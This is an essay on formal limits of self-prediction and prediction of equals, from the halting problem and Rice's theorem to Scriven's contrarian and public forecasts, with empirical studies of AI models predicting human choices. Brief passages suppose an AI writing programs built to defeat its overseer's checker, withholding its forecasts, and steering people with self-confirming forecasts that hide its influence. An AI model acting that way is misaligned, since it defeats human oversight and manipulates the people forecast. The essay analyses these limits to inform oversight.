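# Formal limits on an AI predicting itself or its equals, and what they imply for oversight

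## What the halting problem proves, and how to read an impossibility theorem

Several theorems in mathematics and computer science prove that certain kinds of prediction are impossible. They concern systems that try to predict their own behavior, the behavior of an equal, or the behavior of every possible program. The best known goes back to Alan Turing in 1936. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite these theorems as evidence on whether a superhuman system can predict people, whether people can oversee such a system, and whether a system can vouch for the improved successor it builds.

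A limit on prediction could be good or bad for people, depending on whether it stops a machine from predicting them or stops them from predicting the machine. So it matters which limits are real and whom they apply to. A predictor is any system that states what another system, or itself, will do. An overseer is the person or system that must judge whether an AI's behavior is acceptable.

### Programs that run other programs

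A program is a finite list of instructions written as text, so one program can take another as its input, the way a spell-checker takes a letter. Arora and Barak (2006), in *Complexity Theory*, identify this fact as the common tool of a family of impossibility proofs.

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, designed a universal machine that can simulate any other machine. Its tape starts with the other machine's coded instructions. In each round, the universal machine looks up the last recorded state of the other machine, finds the instruction that applies, and writes down the resulting state. After enough rounds, it has reproduced whatever the other machine would have done. The bookkeeping adds some steps, but not many. According to the University of Washington notes *lecture 5*, a universal machine needs roughly a constant times r log r steps to simulate r steps.

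The obvious way to predict a program is to simulate it by running a copy, but a program that has not stopped after a million steps may stop on the next one or run forever.

### A program that does the opposite

The halting problem is the task of deciding, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops. No program can do this. Strachey (1965) published a very short proof in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. Turing had explained a proof to him twelve years earlier, but he had forgotten it.

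Suppose someone hands over a perfect predictor, T. For the text of any program, T finishes its work, outputs either "stops" or "runs forever", and is never wrong. Strachey's program P uses T as a component:

```
program P:
    if T(P) = "stops" then loop forever
    otherwise stop
```

When P runs, it loops forever if T's output for P is "stops", and it stops if the output is "runs forever". T is wrong either way, so no such T exists.

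This is a diagonal argument, a proof that builds a case which does the opposite of whatever a supposed perfect predictor outputs about it. The name comes from a grid that lists all programs down the side and again across the top, with each cell showing what the row's program does when given the column's program as input. A program that reverses every entry on the diagonal differs from each row in at least one cell, so it cannot be in the list.

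The proof can let P refer to itself because of a result called the recursion theorem. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) explains that, given any program that takes a program's text as one of its inputs, we can construct another that does the same thing with its own text as that input.

Turing thought that a proof by doing the opposite, though sound, might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he chose another. His paper is about machines that print digits forever (the name "halting problem" dates from the 1950s). He imagined a machine that tests every machine in turn to see whether it prints forever, and copies out one digit from each that passes. Eventually it must test itself. It cannot fail itself, because it does print forever, and it cannot pass itself, because it would then have to copy a digit it is still working out.

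The proof establishes less than its reputation suggests, because it doesn't produce a program whose behavior nobody can predict. Strachey built P to defeat one predictor, T. Another predictor may be right about P, though a different program can be built to defeat that predictor. Anyone who knows T's output for P also knows what P does.

The halting problem is asymmetric in a way that matters for oversight. Anyone can confirm that a program stops by waiting until it does, but no amount of waiting confirms that it never will. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this to rules of the form "never do X" for programs that an AI assistant writes. Watching a program run will eventually reveal any violation, but no procedure can clear every program that keeps the rule. In one example, a short program goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs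 the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and that conjecture was still open in November 2026. Nobody can yet judge whether this program is safe, but a proof of the conjecture would show that it is.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice showed in his 1951 dissertation that halting is typical of the properties of what programs compute in being undecidable. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behavior has a given non-trivial property. Behavior here means which outputs follow from which inputs, and a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text alone, such as whether it contains the word "delete", which any editor can check.

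*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives a short proof that turns a question about halting into a question about the property. Suppose the property is "outputs the word *attack* for some input", and q is a program that has it. To find out whether a program M stops on an input w, someone could write a new program that first runs M on w without outputting anything and then, if M stops, behaves like q. The new program outputs *attack* for some input if and only if M stops on w. A perfect detector for the property would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same method works for other properties, except that if a program that runs forever without output already has the property, q has to be a program that lacks it.

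Computer scientists call a class of yes-or-no questions undecidable if no single program answers every question in the class correctly. The word describes the class as a whole, but it is easy to misread as describing each question in it.

People often invoke Rice's theorem in arguments about AI. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), for example, recommends that instructors use it to show students why guarantees of "aligned" behavior in AI systems can never be total. That is correct for a checking tool that must accept any program. A forum post, *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, suggested that one AI could not learn from another's source code how the other makes decisions, even if the two were clones. Commenters quickly refuted this. The program "return 0" provably stops. The programming language Coq accepts only programs that its checker can show to stop, so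 its users routinely get machine-made halting proofs. If the post's argument worked, it would also rule out proving anything about any program.

The commenters were right, and their point applies to oversight. Rice's theorem limits an overseer who must give a verdict on every program that arrives, but an overseer who may choose which system to run and refuse the rest needs only one system with a proof. Such a proof may well be out of practical reach for a large neural network, but for reasons other than Rice's theorem.

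### When every program stops

Real computers have finite memory, and real tasks have deadlines. A machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, so within that many steps it either stops or returns to an earlier state and repeats forever. Halting is therefore decidable in principle for every computer that exists. This is not much use in practice, because even with a million bits of memory, the number of states has about 300,000 digits. Deadlines help more, because a program can always find out what another program outputs within t steps by running it for t steps. The formal limits that remain for real computers come from results other than the halting theorem.

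Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a weaker limit that still holds, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. It shows that programs can solve strictly more problems when they have more time. The textbook *introduction to theoretical computer science* (2019) states that for every k, programs can compute some functions in about n^(k+1) steps, on inputs of length n, that no program can compute in about n^k. *lecture 5* gives a finer version, in which programs can solve more problems within time t(n) than within a shorter time r(n) whenever r(n) log r(n) grows more slowly than t(n). Computing the hard function in that proof means predicting what a given machine outputs within t steps when its input is its own description. Simulating the machine gives the answer, and no general method is much faster in the worst case.

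Pérez-Acle applies the same idea to a checker. Suppose D is always right about whether a program will take some action within T steps. Write a program d that runs D on d's own text, then takes the action if D's verdict is "it will not", and does nothing if the verdict is "it will". Any verdict that arrives while d still has steps left is wrong. Since D is never wrong, its verdict must come too late for d to use, and on a standard model of a computer this gives

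c (t + ℓ) ≥ T − c₀

Here t is the number of steps D takes, ℓ is the length of its input (which grows only with the logarithm of T), c is roughly the number of steps d spends on each step of D, and c₀ is a fixed overhead. So t is at least about T/c, and no way of analyzing the program text can do better than that on every program. Pérez-Acle also ran the construction, testing eight checkers against programs written to defeat them, with budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the whole budget was right every time and took T + 1 steps. One that simulated half the budget was wrong every time, as were one that searched the program text for the forbidden operation and one that flipped a coin.

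If two machines have the same computing budget, therefore, neither can be guaranteed to predict every machine of the other's kind both correctly and well in advance. In the worst case, the prediction arrives at about the same time as the event.

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, extends the argument to human decisions, assuming that a computer could in principle simulate the physics behind them. Any general method for predicting what deciders will decide must sometimes take longer than the deciders themselves. Lloyd suggests that this is why people feel free, since they cannot know a decision without going through it. That much follows from the argument, but Lloyd also writes that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must spend as much effort as we do "on average". The theorem doesn't show this, because it covers only the worst case. Lloyd himself describes a counterexample.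 At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu at length, convinced that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife had known all along he would.

### Four questions for an impossibility theorem

The theorems above are all true, but a reader who ignores one of their conditions can draw the wrong conclusion. Readers can identify the conditions by asking four questions. These questions work equally well for other kinds of results, such as the proof that no program can contain every superintelligence, or David Wolpert's theorems about devices that predict each other.

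1. Does it cover all systems or one given system? Take a pocket calculator with eight digits and four operations. It runs a program, so it belongs to the class for which Rice's theorem rules out a perfect general checker. Yet anyone who knows arithmetic can work out beforehand what it will display for any two numbers, and one proof about its circuits covers every case at once. A second calculator of the same model predicts the first one perfectly, provided someone presses the keys on it earlier. Lloyd makes a similar remark about a thermostat, which has two internal states and no surprises. A theorem about all programs leaves open what anyone can know about this one.

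2. Does it demand certainty or high accuracy? Here "accuracy" can mean two things. Pérez-Acle shows that tossing coins does not rescue a checker that has to be right at least two times in three on *every* program. Being right about most programs is another matter. Among 2.2 million randomly generated programs, only 1.6 percent ever performed the forbidden operation. Even for the longest programs, watching the first 32 steps missed just 0.2 percent of the offenders, and watching 128 steps missed none. Programs that people write are also manageable. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, gave language models 2,328 C programs from a software-verification contest and had them predict whether each one always terminates. GPT-5, a model from 2025, reached F1 scores (a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) of 0.98 on the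 programs that terminate and 0.97 on those that do not. Proof was harder. Only 41 percent of its correct "does not terminate" verdicts came with a demonstration that an independent checker accepted. None of this should reassure an overseer too much, since random programs and contest programs do not go looking for gaps in the checker. An AI that wanted to get past its overseer might write something closer to P.

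3. Does the subject learn the prediction? P contains a working copy of T, so it has the prediction in hand before it acts. Take the copy away and the contradiction disappears. A calculator could do nothing with a forecast of its own display, and a person cannot set out to falsify a forecast that sits in a sealed envelope. Lloyd accepts this for people too: a neuroscientist who monitors someone's neural signals might correctly predict a decision before the person knows it. What the theorem limits there is the person's own foreknowledge.

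4. What resources does each side have? The time-bounded proof needs the subject to run the predictor inside its own budget. If the predictor takes ten times as many steps as the subject has, the subject cannot do that, and the predictor can simply simulate it. The theorem counts steps, moreover, and not seconds, so a predictor on faster hardware can do all that work and still finish first. Memory matters as well. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker which is always right about programs with m bits of memory must itself use more than about m bits, less an allowance for the size of its own code. That can sound like a proof that a small overseer cannot judge a large system, but it binds only a checker that never errs on any program of that size. And the advantage does not always lie on the same side. A superhuman system that predicts people would presumably have the larger budget, while people who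 oversee it would have the smaller one, as would a system that has to judge a more capable successor.

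## Predictions that reach the person they are about

Strachey's program P defeats its predictor by running a copy of it and then doing the opposite of what the copy predicts. Philosophers have long discussed a human version, in which a waiter tells a customer that she will order the soup and she orders the salad to prove him wrong. Some philosophers concluded from such cases that human behavior is unpredictable in principle. Economists found in 1954 that a forecaster who addresses a crowd can often make a prediction that stays correct after the crowd hears it.

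### Forecasts that change their subject

Karl Popper set out an early version of the problem in 1950, in an article on indeterminism in physics. He started from the fact that a predictor is a physical machine. To predict its own future completely, the machine needs a full description of its present state, but producing the description changes that state, and the description must then cover itself. Popper's limit applies to complete self-prediction, and partial predictions are still possible. A laptop can forecast when its battery will run out because the forecasting program can allow for the little power it uses.

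Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, applied a related idea to people in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). A scientist who can read the entire state of the customer's brain might calculate that she will order the soup. If she comes to believe this, her brain changes, and the calculation no longer describes it. The scientist could allow for the change and look for a forecast that will be right if she believes it. Even if such a forecast exists, it is only sure to be right if she believes it, so she makes no mistake by rejecting it. MacKay concluded that before she chooses, there is no forecast of her choice that she would be wrong to reject. A scientist who doesn't tell her the forecast can still be right every time. MacKay's indeterminacy is about what the customer has reason to believe, and it leaves open how much other people can know about her.

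### The contrarian

Scriven (1965) sought a stronger conclusion in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*. He considers a contrarian, who cares more about falsifying a forecast than about which option she gets. She may not need to hear the forecast, because predictors' actions often reveal what they expect. When an insurance agent reads a man's driving record and immediately rejects his application, the man learns that the agent expects another accident, and he may drive more carefully. Without such a hint, a contrarian can try to work out the forecast herself.

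Scriven's proof has three conditions. First, the contrarian chooses rationally between two or more options, and she can take any of them. Second, surprising the predictor is worth more to her than the difference between her best and worst options. In symbols, u > max ūᵢ − min ūᵢ, where u is the value to her of a surprise and ūᵢ is the value to her of option i if the predictor has foreseen it. Third, she knows what information the predictor has and can work out what follows from it before she must choose.

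Suppose that the predictor's information implies that she will order the soup. She works this out too, and orders the salad. So the information either contains something false or doesn't imply any particular choice. Scriven stresses how this differs from the familiar advice to keep forecasts secret, which assumes that the predictor can make a forecast. Here the predictor has no grounds for making one.

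The predictor can't solve this by expecting defiance and reversing the forecast, because the contrarian reconstructs whatever forecast the predictor finally settles on, however many times it is reversed. A bystander may do better by predicting that the contrarian will do the opposite of what the predictor expects. If she knows what the bystander knows, she can defy the bystander instead, but she can't defy both when her only options are soup and salad. Scriven notes that a person with n options can falsify at most n − 1 predictors at once.

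Another objection is that she could not defy a forecast from a predictor who knew everything about her. Scriven answered with an experiment on himself. Someone guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. An all-knowing predictor might have announced the opposite, so one round proves little. But the chance that every guess differed from the all-knowing predictor's is a half after one round, a quarter after two, and soon negligible. This is convincing for announced forecasts, since hearing "left" does not force anyone's head to the left. The contrarian in the proof, however, has to reconstruct the forecast about her, which takes computation.

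Lewis and Richardson attacked the proof at this point in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). The predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor had everything it could need to succeed, including enough computation to finish. The contrarian also needs enough computation to finish, and how much each needs depends on the other. The predictor has to follow her reasoning to forecast her choice, and her reasoning includes a reconstruction of the predictor's.

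Suppose, for illustration, that following another party's calculation always takes ten steps more than that party has available. If the predictor has p steps and the contrarian has a, then the predictor finishes only if p ≥ a + 10, and the contrarian finishes only if a ≥ p + 10. No two numbers satisfy both conditions. If the predictor has at least ten steps more than the contrarian, the contrarian cannot finish and the forecast comes true. With any smaller lead, or none, the predictor cannot finish and must guess. Scriven assumed that both could finish. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it.

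Lewis and Richardson trace the mistake to an ambiguity. Any predictor could face a contrarian with enough computation to escape it, and any contrarian could face a predictor with enough to succeed. Neither claim implies the conclusion Scriven wanted, that some contrarian escapes every predictor. Lewis and Richardson also consider a contrarian with no limit at all, who postpones her choice until she has either reconstructed the forecast or learned that the predictor cannot finish. But the predictor could then be unlimited too. Unless the premise is true after all, both would keep calculating forever, which Lewis and Richardson do not accept as possible even in principle.

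I find their reply decisive against Scriven's general claim, but the contrarian still has an easier defense, which is to choose at random. With n equally likely options, this reduces the predictor's chance of success to 1 in n, and she doesn't have to reconstruct anything.

### A box with two lights

If the predictor has to reveal its forecast, there is no longer a race to finish calculating. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone enters a forecast of which light will flash, and the box flashes the other one. Such a counterpredictive device is easy to build and needs no motives or intelligence.

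The device poses a problem for a famous illustration of determinism, the doctrine that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that an intellect which knew every force and every position could calculate the whole future. If this intellect has to enter its forecast into the box, the box's design means the forecast must be wrong, even though it should be right by Laplace's reasoning. Calculating faster doesn't help, because the forecast has to be entered before the light comes on.

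None of this counts against determinism. The box is deterministic because it always flashes the color that the forecast didn't name, so anyone who sees which forecast goes in knows which light will flash. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, adds that an intelligence outside the universe could predict the box perfectly, because the box could not react to its forecast. Even Scriven, who rejected predictability in principle, thought that his argument did not refute determinism. A contrarian's choice can be explained exactly afterwards even if nobody could have inferred it beforehand.

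Even if the laws fix the future, it doesn't follow that someone inside the world could know the future and announce it. Philosophers disagree about why. Ismael argues that facts about the past fix a future event only if they are complete, and that nobody inside the world can have the complete set. According to relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so an event one second from now can depend on things up to 300,000 kilometers away, and no signal from them has reached the predictor yet. Ismael also argues that the forecast is itself one of the causes of the flash, so the predictor would first have to predict its own forecast and then revise the forecast in light of that.

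Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, reply that the puzzle can be solved without denying that Laplace's intellect could exist. They imagine someone who claims to predict correctly that you will have eggs for breakfast, but adds that, because you hear this, you will choose not to. That is incoherent whether or not the laws of nature are deterministic. A being that received news directly from the future would face the same obstacle.

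Dorst agrees that this is not strictly a paradox. An intellect that is always right and a working box that receives its forecasts cannot both exist, just as a perfect halting checker and the program built to contradict it cannot both exist. But Dorst still wants an explanation, and finds one in the view that laws of nature are summaries of everything that happens, including in the future. On that view, a predictor with such a box in its future cannot already know all the laws.

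Garrett and Joaquin seem right about the box. Someone who knows nothing about what is happening 300,000 kilometers away can easily predict the box if they keep the forecast away from it, but fails if the forecast has to go in. Ignorance of distant events may well rule out Laplace's intellect, but it can't explain this difference, because the person has the same knowledge in both cases.

### Public forecasts that come true

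The box accepts only two forecasts and falsifies both. Crowds usually react less sharply. After pre-election polls are published, some voters move toward the leading party (the bandwagon effect) and others toward the trailing one (the underdog effect), as Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues describe in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*. The economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in an article on election forecasts the same year, proved that a published forecast can often still be correct.

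Palacio-Vera (2023) states the result in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the outcome once people have reacted to it. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P, in which case P is called a fixed point. At least one fixed point exists if the outcome stays within fixed bounds and R is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

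Suppose announcing a vote share of p for a candidate produces an actual share of 0.6 − 0.2p. This is an underdog effect, because a higher forecast lowers the candidate's actual share.

| Announced share | Actual share | Actual minus announced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | +0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0.54 | +0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.60 |

The correct forecast satisfies p = 0.6 − 0.2p, which gives 1.2p = 0.6, so p = 0.5. The voters react to the announcement of 50 percent, but the forecast already allows for their reaction.

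The last column shows why a solution must exist. At an announced share of 0, the actual share cannot be lower than the forecast, and at 1 it cannot be higher. If the difference between the actual and announced shares changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere from 0 to 1. This holds for any continuous reaction to a forecast of a single share, and Brouwer's theorem extends the result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

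An all-or-nothing contrarian has no such point. If 1 means soup and 0 means salad, announcing 1 produces 0, and announcing 0 produces 1. Announcing a probability doesn't help if she orders the soup whenever the announced chance of soup is below one half and the salad otherwise. The outcome jumps from 1 to 0 when the forecast reaches one half, and it never equals the forecast.

A crowd's response to a forecast can also change abruptly. Scriven objected to Simon that the predicted winner changes at 50 percent, so voters may well react abruptly there. Suppose a candidate would get 52 percent without any forecast, but supporters worth five points will desert if he is forecast to win. Any forecast above 50 percent then leads to a result of 47 percent, and any other forecast leads to 52 percent, so every forecast is wrong. If supporters worth only one point would desert, a forecast of 51 percent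 would be correct.

A sealed forecast avoids the problem because people cannot react to what they don't know. R is then constant, so the outcome is r whatever the forecast is, and r is the correct forecast. Sealing also keeps a contrarian from deliberately defying the forecast, unless she can work out what it is.

The 1954 result shows that a correct public forecast exists, but a forecaster may not be able to find it. As Palacio-Vera points out, the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model economy in which people trade under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

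Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows how to find forecasts that are correct in a weaker sense, even if the forecaster does not know R and reactions jump. The forecaster publishes forecasts, observes what happens, adjusts, and finally picks at random among the forecasting rules used along the way. The forecasts must satisfy

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c in a chosen collection

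In this condition, x is what the forecaster knows about a person, p is the forecast, y is the outcome, E is the average over cases, and ε is the permitted error. Each test c can give more weight to some people or forecasts than to others. If the only test is c = 1, forecasts need only match outcomes on average. For suitable collections of tests, the error after n observations is roughly proportional to 1/√n.

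Forecasts can meet this standard and still be useless. Perdomo proves that they can pass a very wide range of tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. Something similar can happen with the contrarian customer. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between announcing a 49 percent and a 51 percent chance of soup. The customer orders soup on the 49 percent days and salad on the others. Rounded to the nearest ten percent, every forecast is 50 percent, which matches how often she orders soup but never helps the kitchen decide what to cook.

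Some situations have more than one correct forecast. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, from people who do the same, like depositors in a bank run. Suppose that 10 percent of depositors withdraw their money if the published forecast is below 50 percent, and 90 percent withdraw it if the forecast is 50 percent or higher. Forecasts of 10 percent and 90 percent would both come true. A forecaster whom the depositors believe can therefore decide whether the bank survives by choosing which correct forecast to publish.

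### When the predictor is the one deciding

Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, argued that a customer reading a menu cannot sensibly predict her own order while she is still deciding, a thesis known as "deliberation crowds out prediction". *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends a weak version, in which she must regard each of her options as a serious possibility, and a strong version, in which she should not assign probabilities to them at all.

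Levi argues for the strong version with a bet. The customer prefers soup to salad and can have either. Someone offers her a ticket that pays $10 if she orders the soup. At any price below $10, she can make a sure profit by buying the ticket and ordering the soup. Decision theorists often measure the strength of a belief by the price a person would pay for such a bet. By that measure, she is already certain that she will order the soup. But then the salad is not a serious possibility, and by the weak thesis it was never an option. The same reasoning removes every option worse than the best, so principles of rational choice have nothing left to exclude. Levi avoids this result by rejecting the assumption that she assigns probabilities to her own choices.

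Wlodek Rabinowicz objected in 2002 that someone willing to buy the ticket and order the soup may not be willing to buy the ticket on its own. If the customer has any doubt about what she will order afterwards, she might refuse to pay $9.99, since she could lose that much and gain only a cent. Levi replies that buying the ticket and ordering the soup is a single option under her control, so there is no room for doubt. In his view, a bet on its own makes sense only for someone who is not deliberating. He concedes that assigning probabilities to one's own options is not incoherent, but argues that those probabilities play no useful part in deciding.

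The bet seems a poor measure of belief here. A boxer who can lose on purpose might pay nearly the full payout for a bet on his own defeat, but this would show what he can arrange, not what he expected before the offer. It is at least as reasonable to stop inferring beliefs from such bets as to give up the beliefs. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek argues, against Levi, that people can rationally assign probabilities to their options while they deliberate. A ban on such probabilities would also extend to the outcomes of those options, so someone deciding whether to take the night train to Boston could have no opinion about how likely she is to be in Boston tomorrow.

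People also need to predict their own failings. Suppose a professor has good reason to accept a book review and write it, but knows from experience that he would never finish. Finishing is up to him, so it seems evasive to treat this as a mere fact about himself, but it would be unwise to ignore it. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) concludes that a strict rule against predicting one's own choices goes too far for imperfect people. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) challenges the idea, inherited from Immanuel Kant, that predicting and deciding belong to separate standpoints. It points to cases where people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do.

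Ismael suggests combining the two activities by treating a decision as a forecast that makes itself true. If someone asks a machine what answer it is about to display, any answer it displays is correct. In the same way, a person cannot be wrong about what she decides, so she can make the decision on grounds other than accuracy. She can then use the decision to predict what she will do. Once she has decided, she can be nearly sure of raising her hand, but less sure of exercising all month.

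Levi's thesis applies only to the person who is deciding. The waiter can think there is a 90 percent chance the customer will order soup while the customer is still reading the menu.

### What a superhuman predictor could do

Even an AI system that predicts people far better than other people do cannot correctly tell a person which option she will choose if she hears the prediction in time, is able to do something else, and is determined to defy it. This is the only firm limit on such a system's predictions about people, and more intelligence or data would not remove it. The limit is narrow, because most people who hear a forecast are not determined to defy it. Someone who hears that she will visit her parents at the holidays will probably still go.

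The barrier disappears if the system keeps its forecast to itself. A contrarian who suspects that a forecast exists would have to reconstruct it before she could defy it, and she would run out of time if the machine were much faster than she is. She could still avoid being predicted by letting a coin flip decide, provided the machine cannot predict the flip, but few people would make major life decisions that way.

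The system's forecasts are harder to keep secret once it acts on them. If it raises a price just before a customer decides to buy, or rejects an application, it reveals its forecast, as the insurance agent did. Scriven concluded that a predictor with secret, effective information about someone should save it until there is a great deal to gain. A system's ordinary behavior may therefore reveal little to an overseer about how well it can predict people.

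These arguments do not rule out a system that steers people with forecasts that come true. If several forecasts would be self-confirming, as in the bank run, a system whose forecasts people believe can publish the one whose outcome it prefers. The steering would not be visible in its record of accuracy. Perdomo notes that someone who looked only at the resulting data might think that the predictor was very good and had no influence on events. To detect the steering, an overseer would need to know what would have happened if the system had published a different forecast, or none.

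## How well AI systems predict people

Most people never hear the forecasts that banks, shops and researchers make about them, so they cannot defy them. How well a machine can predict such people is an empirical question. Recent experiments have tested predictions of single laboratory choices, survey answers, and events years later, such as a birth. Accuracy varies widely among them, for reasons that have little to do with the theorems.

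### Choices in the laboratory

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will choose in psychology experiments. The team built it from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta. To do this, they rewrote the records of 160 experiments as plain text. A typical record contains the player's instructions to choose between two slot machines, followed by each choice and the points it earned. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. The team then fine-tuned Llama on this dataset, training it further to give higher probabilities to the choices people had made.

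In the main test, Centaur learned from 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and predicted the choices of the other 10 percent. The score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better, and giving each of two options a probability of one half scores 0.69. The competitors were Llama without the extra training and 14 cognitive and statistical models, most of them formulas that psychologists had developed for particular tasks. Three further tests changed the experiment itself.

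| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story (magic carpets, not spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option added to a two-option game | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur beat the specialized cognitive model in all but one of the familiar experiments, but the margin was modest. Its score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64 percent for the choice the person made, compared with 57 percent for the cognitive models' score of 0.56. The comparison also favors Centaur somewhat, because Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model once for all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*.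 In the three-option test, the cognitive model used settings from a two-option game and did little better than guessing, which would score 1.10.

Critics soon asked where Centaur's advantage over the cognitive models came from. People's choices depend partly on their own earlier choices, whatever the task. Xie and Zhu found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that Centaur could beat the cognitive models even when the text described no task. In other tasks, Centaur did worse than those models once the researchers removed the history of choices.

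A group at Zhejiang University went further in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025). They took the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best and replaced the instructions with one telling it to answer "J" every time. A model that followed this instruction would have predicted people badly, but Centaur still predicted them better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. It did score worse than with the original instructions, so the task description makes some difference.

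Another criticism is that Centaur can fail when it plays a game itself instead of predicting a person's next choice. Suppose one slot machine pays more often for 50 rounds and then the other one does. The rule "same choice as last time" will predict a human player correctly in most rounds, because people rarely switch. If the rule plays the game itself, it stays with the first machine forever. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur failed in this way in some runs, although they compared its play with data from a learning formula, not from people. In a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training, a specialized model predicted people better than Centaur did and played more like them.

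The evidence on how Centaur plays on its own is mixed. Binz and colleagues let it play a slot-machine game that has short and long versions, and it earned about as many points as people did (54.1 against 52.8). Namazova and colleagues used the same game and found that Centaur did not reproduce the game's best-known effect, that people explore more when they have more rounds left.

Pirolli (2025) concludes in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur leads toward a model of behavior without cognition. Critics quoted by *Science* (2025) noted that it can recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. These objections are serious for understanding how the mind works, but they matter less for forecasting, because a person's habit of repeating choices is as useful a clue as any other while conditions stay the same. However, a forecaster who relies on such habits has to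 observe the person for a while first, and will probably fail when conditions change.

### Answers to survey questions

People do not always give the same answer when asked a question twice, and a fair test of a predictor has to allow for that. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then again two weeks later.

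The 2024 version of the study by Park and colleagues became known for a figure of 85 percent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure was relative to the participants' own consistency, and that simulations built from demographic facts alone reached about 70 percent on the same scale. The researchers repeated the work for a 2026 revision with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer Anthropic model. The table shows the percentage of answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, that each method predicted correctly.

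| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation with Claude covers about two thirds of the gap between the score from giving everyone the most common answer and people's own consistency. The fine-tuned model covers almost four fifths. This measure is more informative than dividing the simulation's score by people's own consistency (72.8 / 79.5, or 92 percent), because giving everyone the most common answer already gives 75 percent on that scale.

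A good enough model could predict people's answers better than their own earlier answers do, so a person's consistency is not a strict limit on how accurately a model can predict them. Suppose someone answers a yes-or-no question at random, saying "yes" 90 percent of the time. Two of her answers agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts "yes" is right 90 percent of the time.

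The simulations did much worse at predicting what people do with money. In five economic games with real payments, the best-informed simulations had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting that everyone would make the average choice. When the participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by an average of 0.21. The simulated players' choices were closer to the ones that earn the most than real people's were. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves but not how they act when they have incentives.

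### Events years later

Life outcomes are even harder to predict. Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported the best-known test, the Fragile Families Challenge, in 2020. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), 160 teams received data from a survey of more than 4,000 American families. They used its records from a child's birth to age 9 to predict six outcomes at age 15. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average for everyone. The best entry for school grades scored 0.19.

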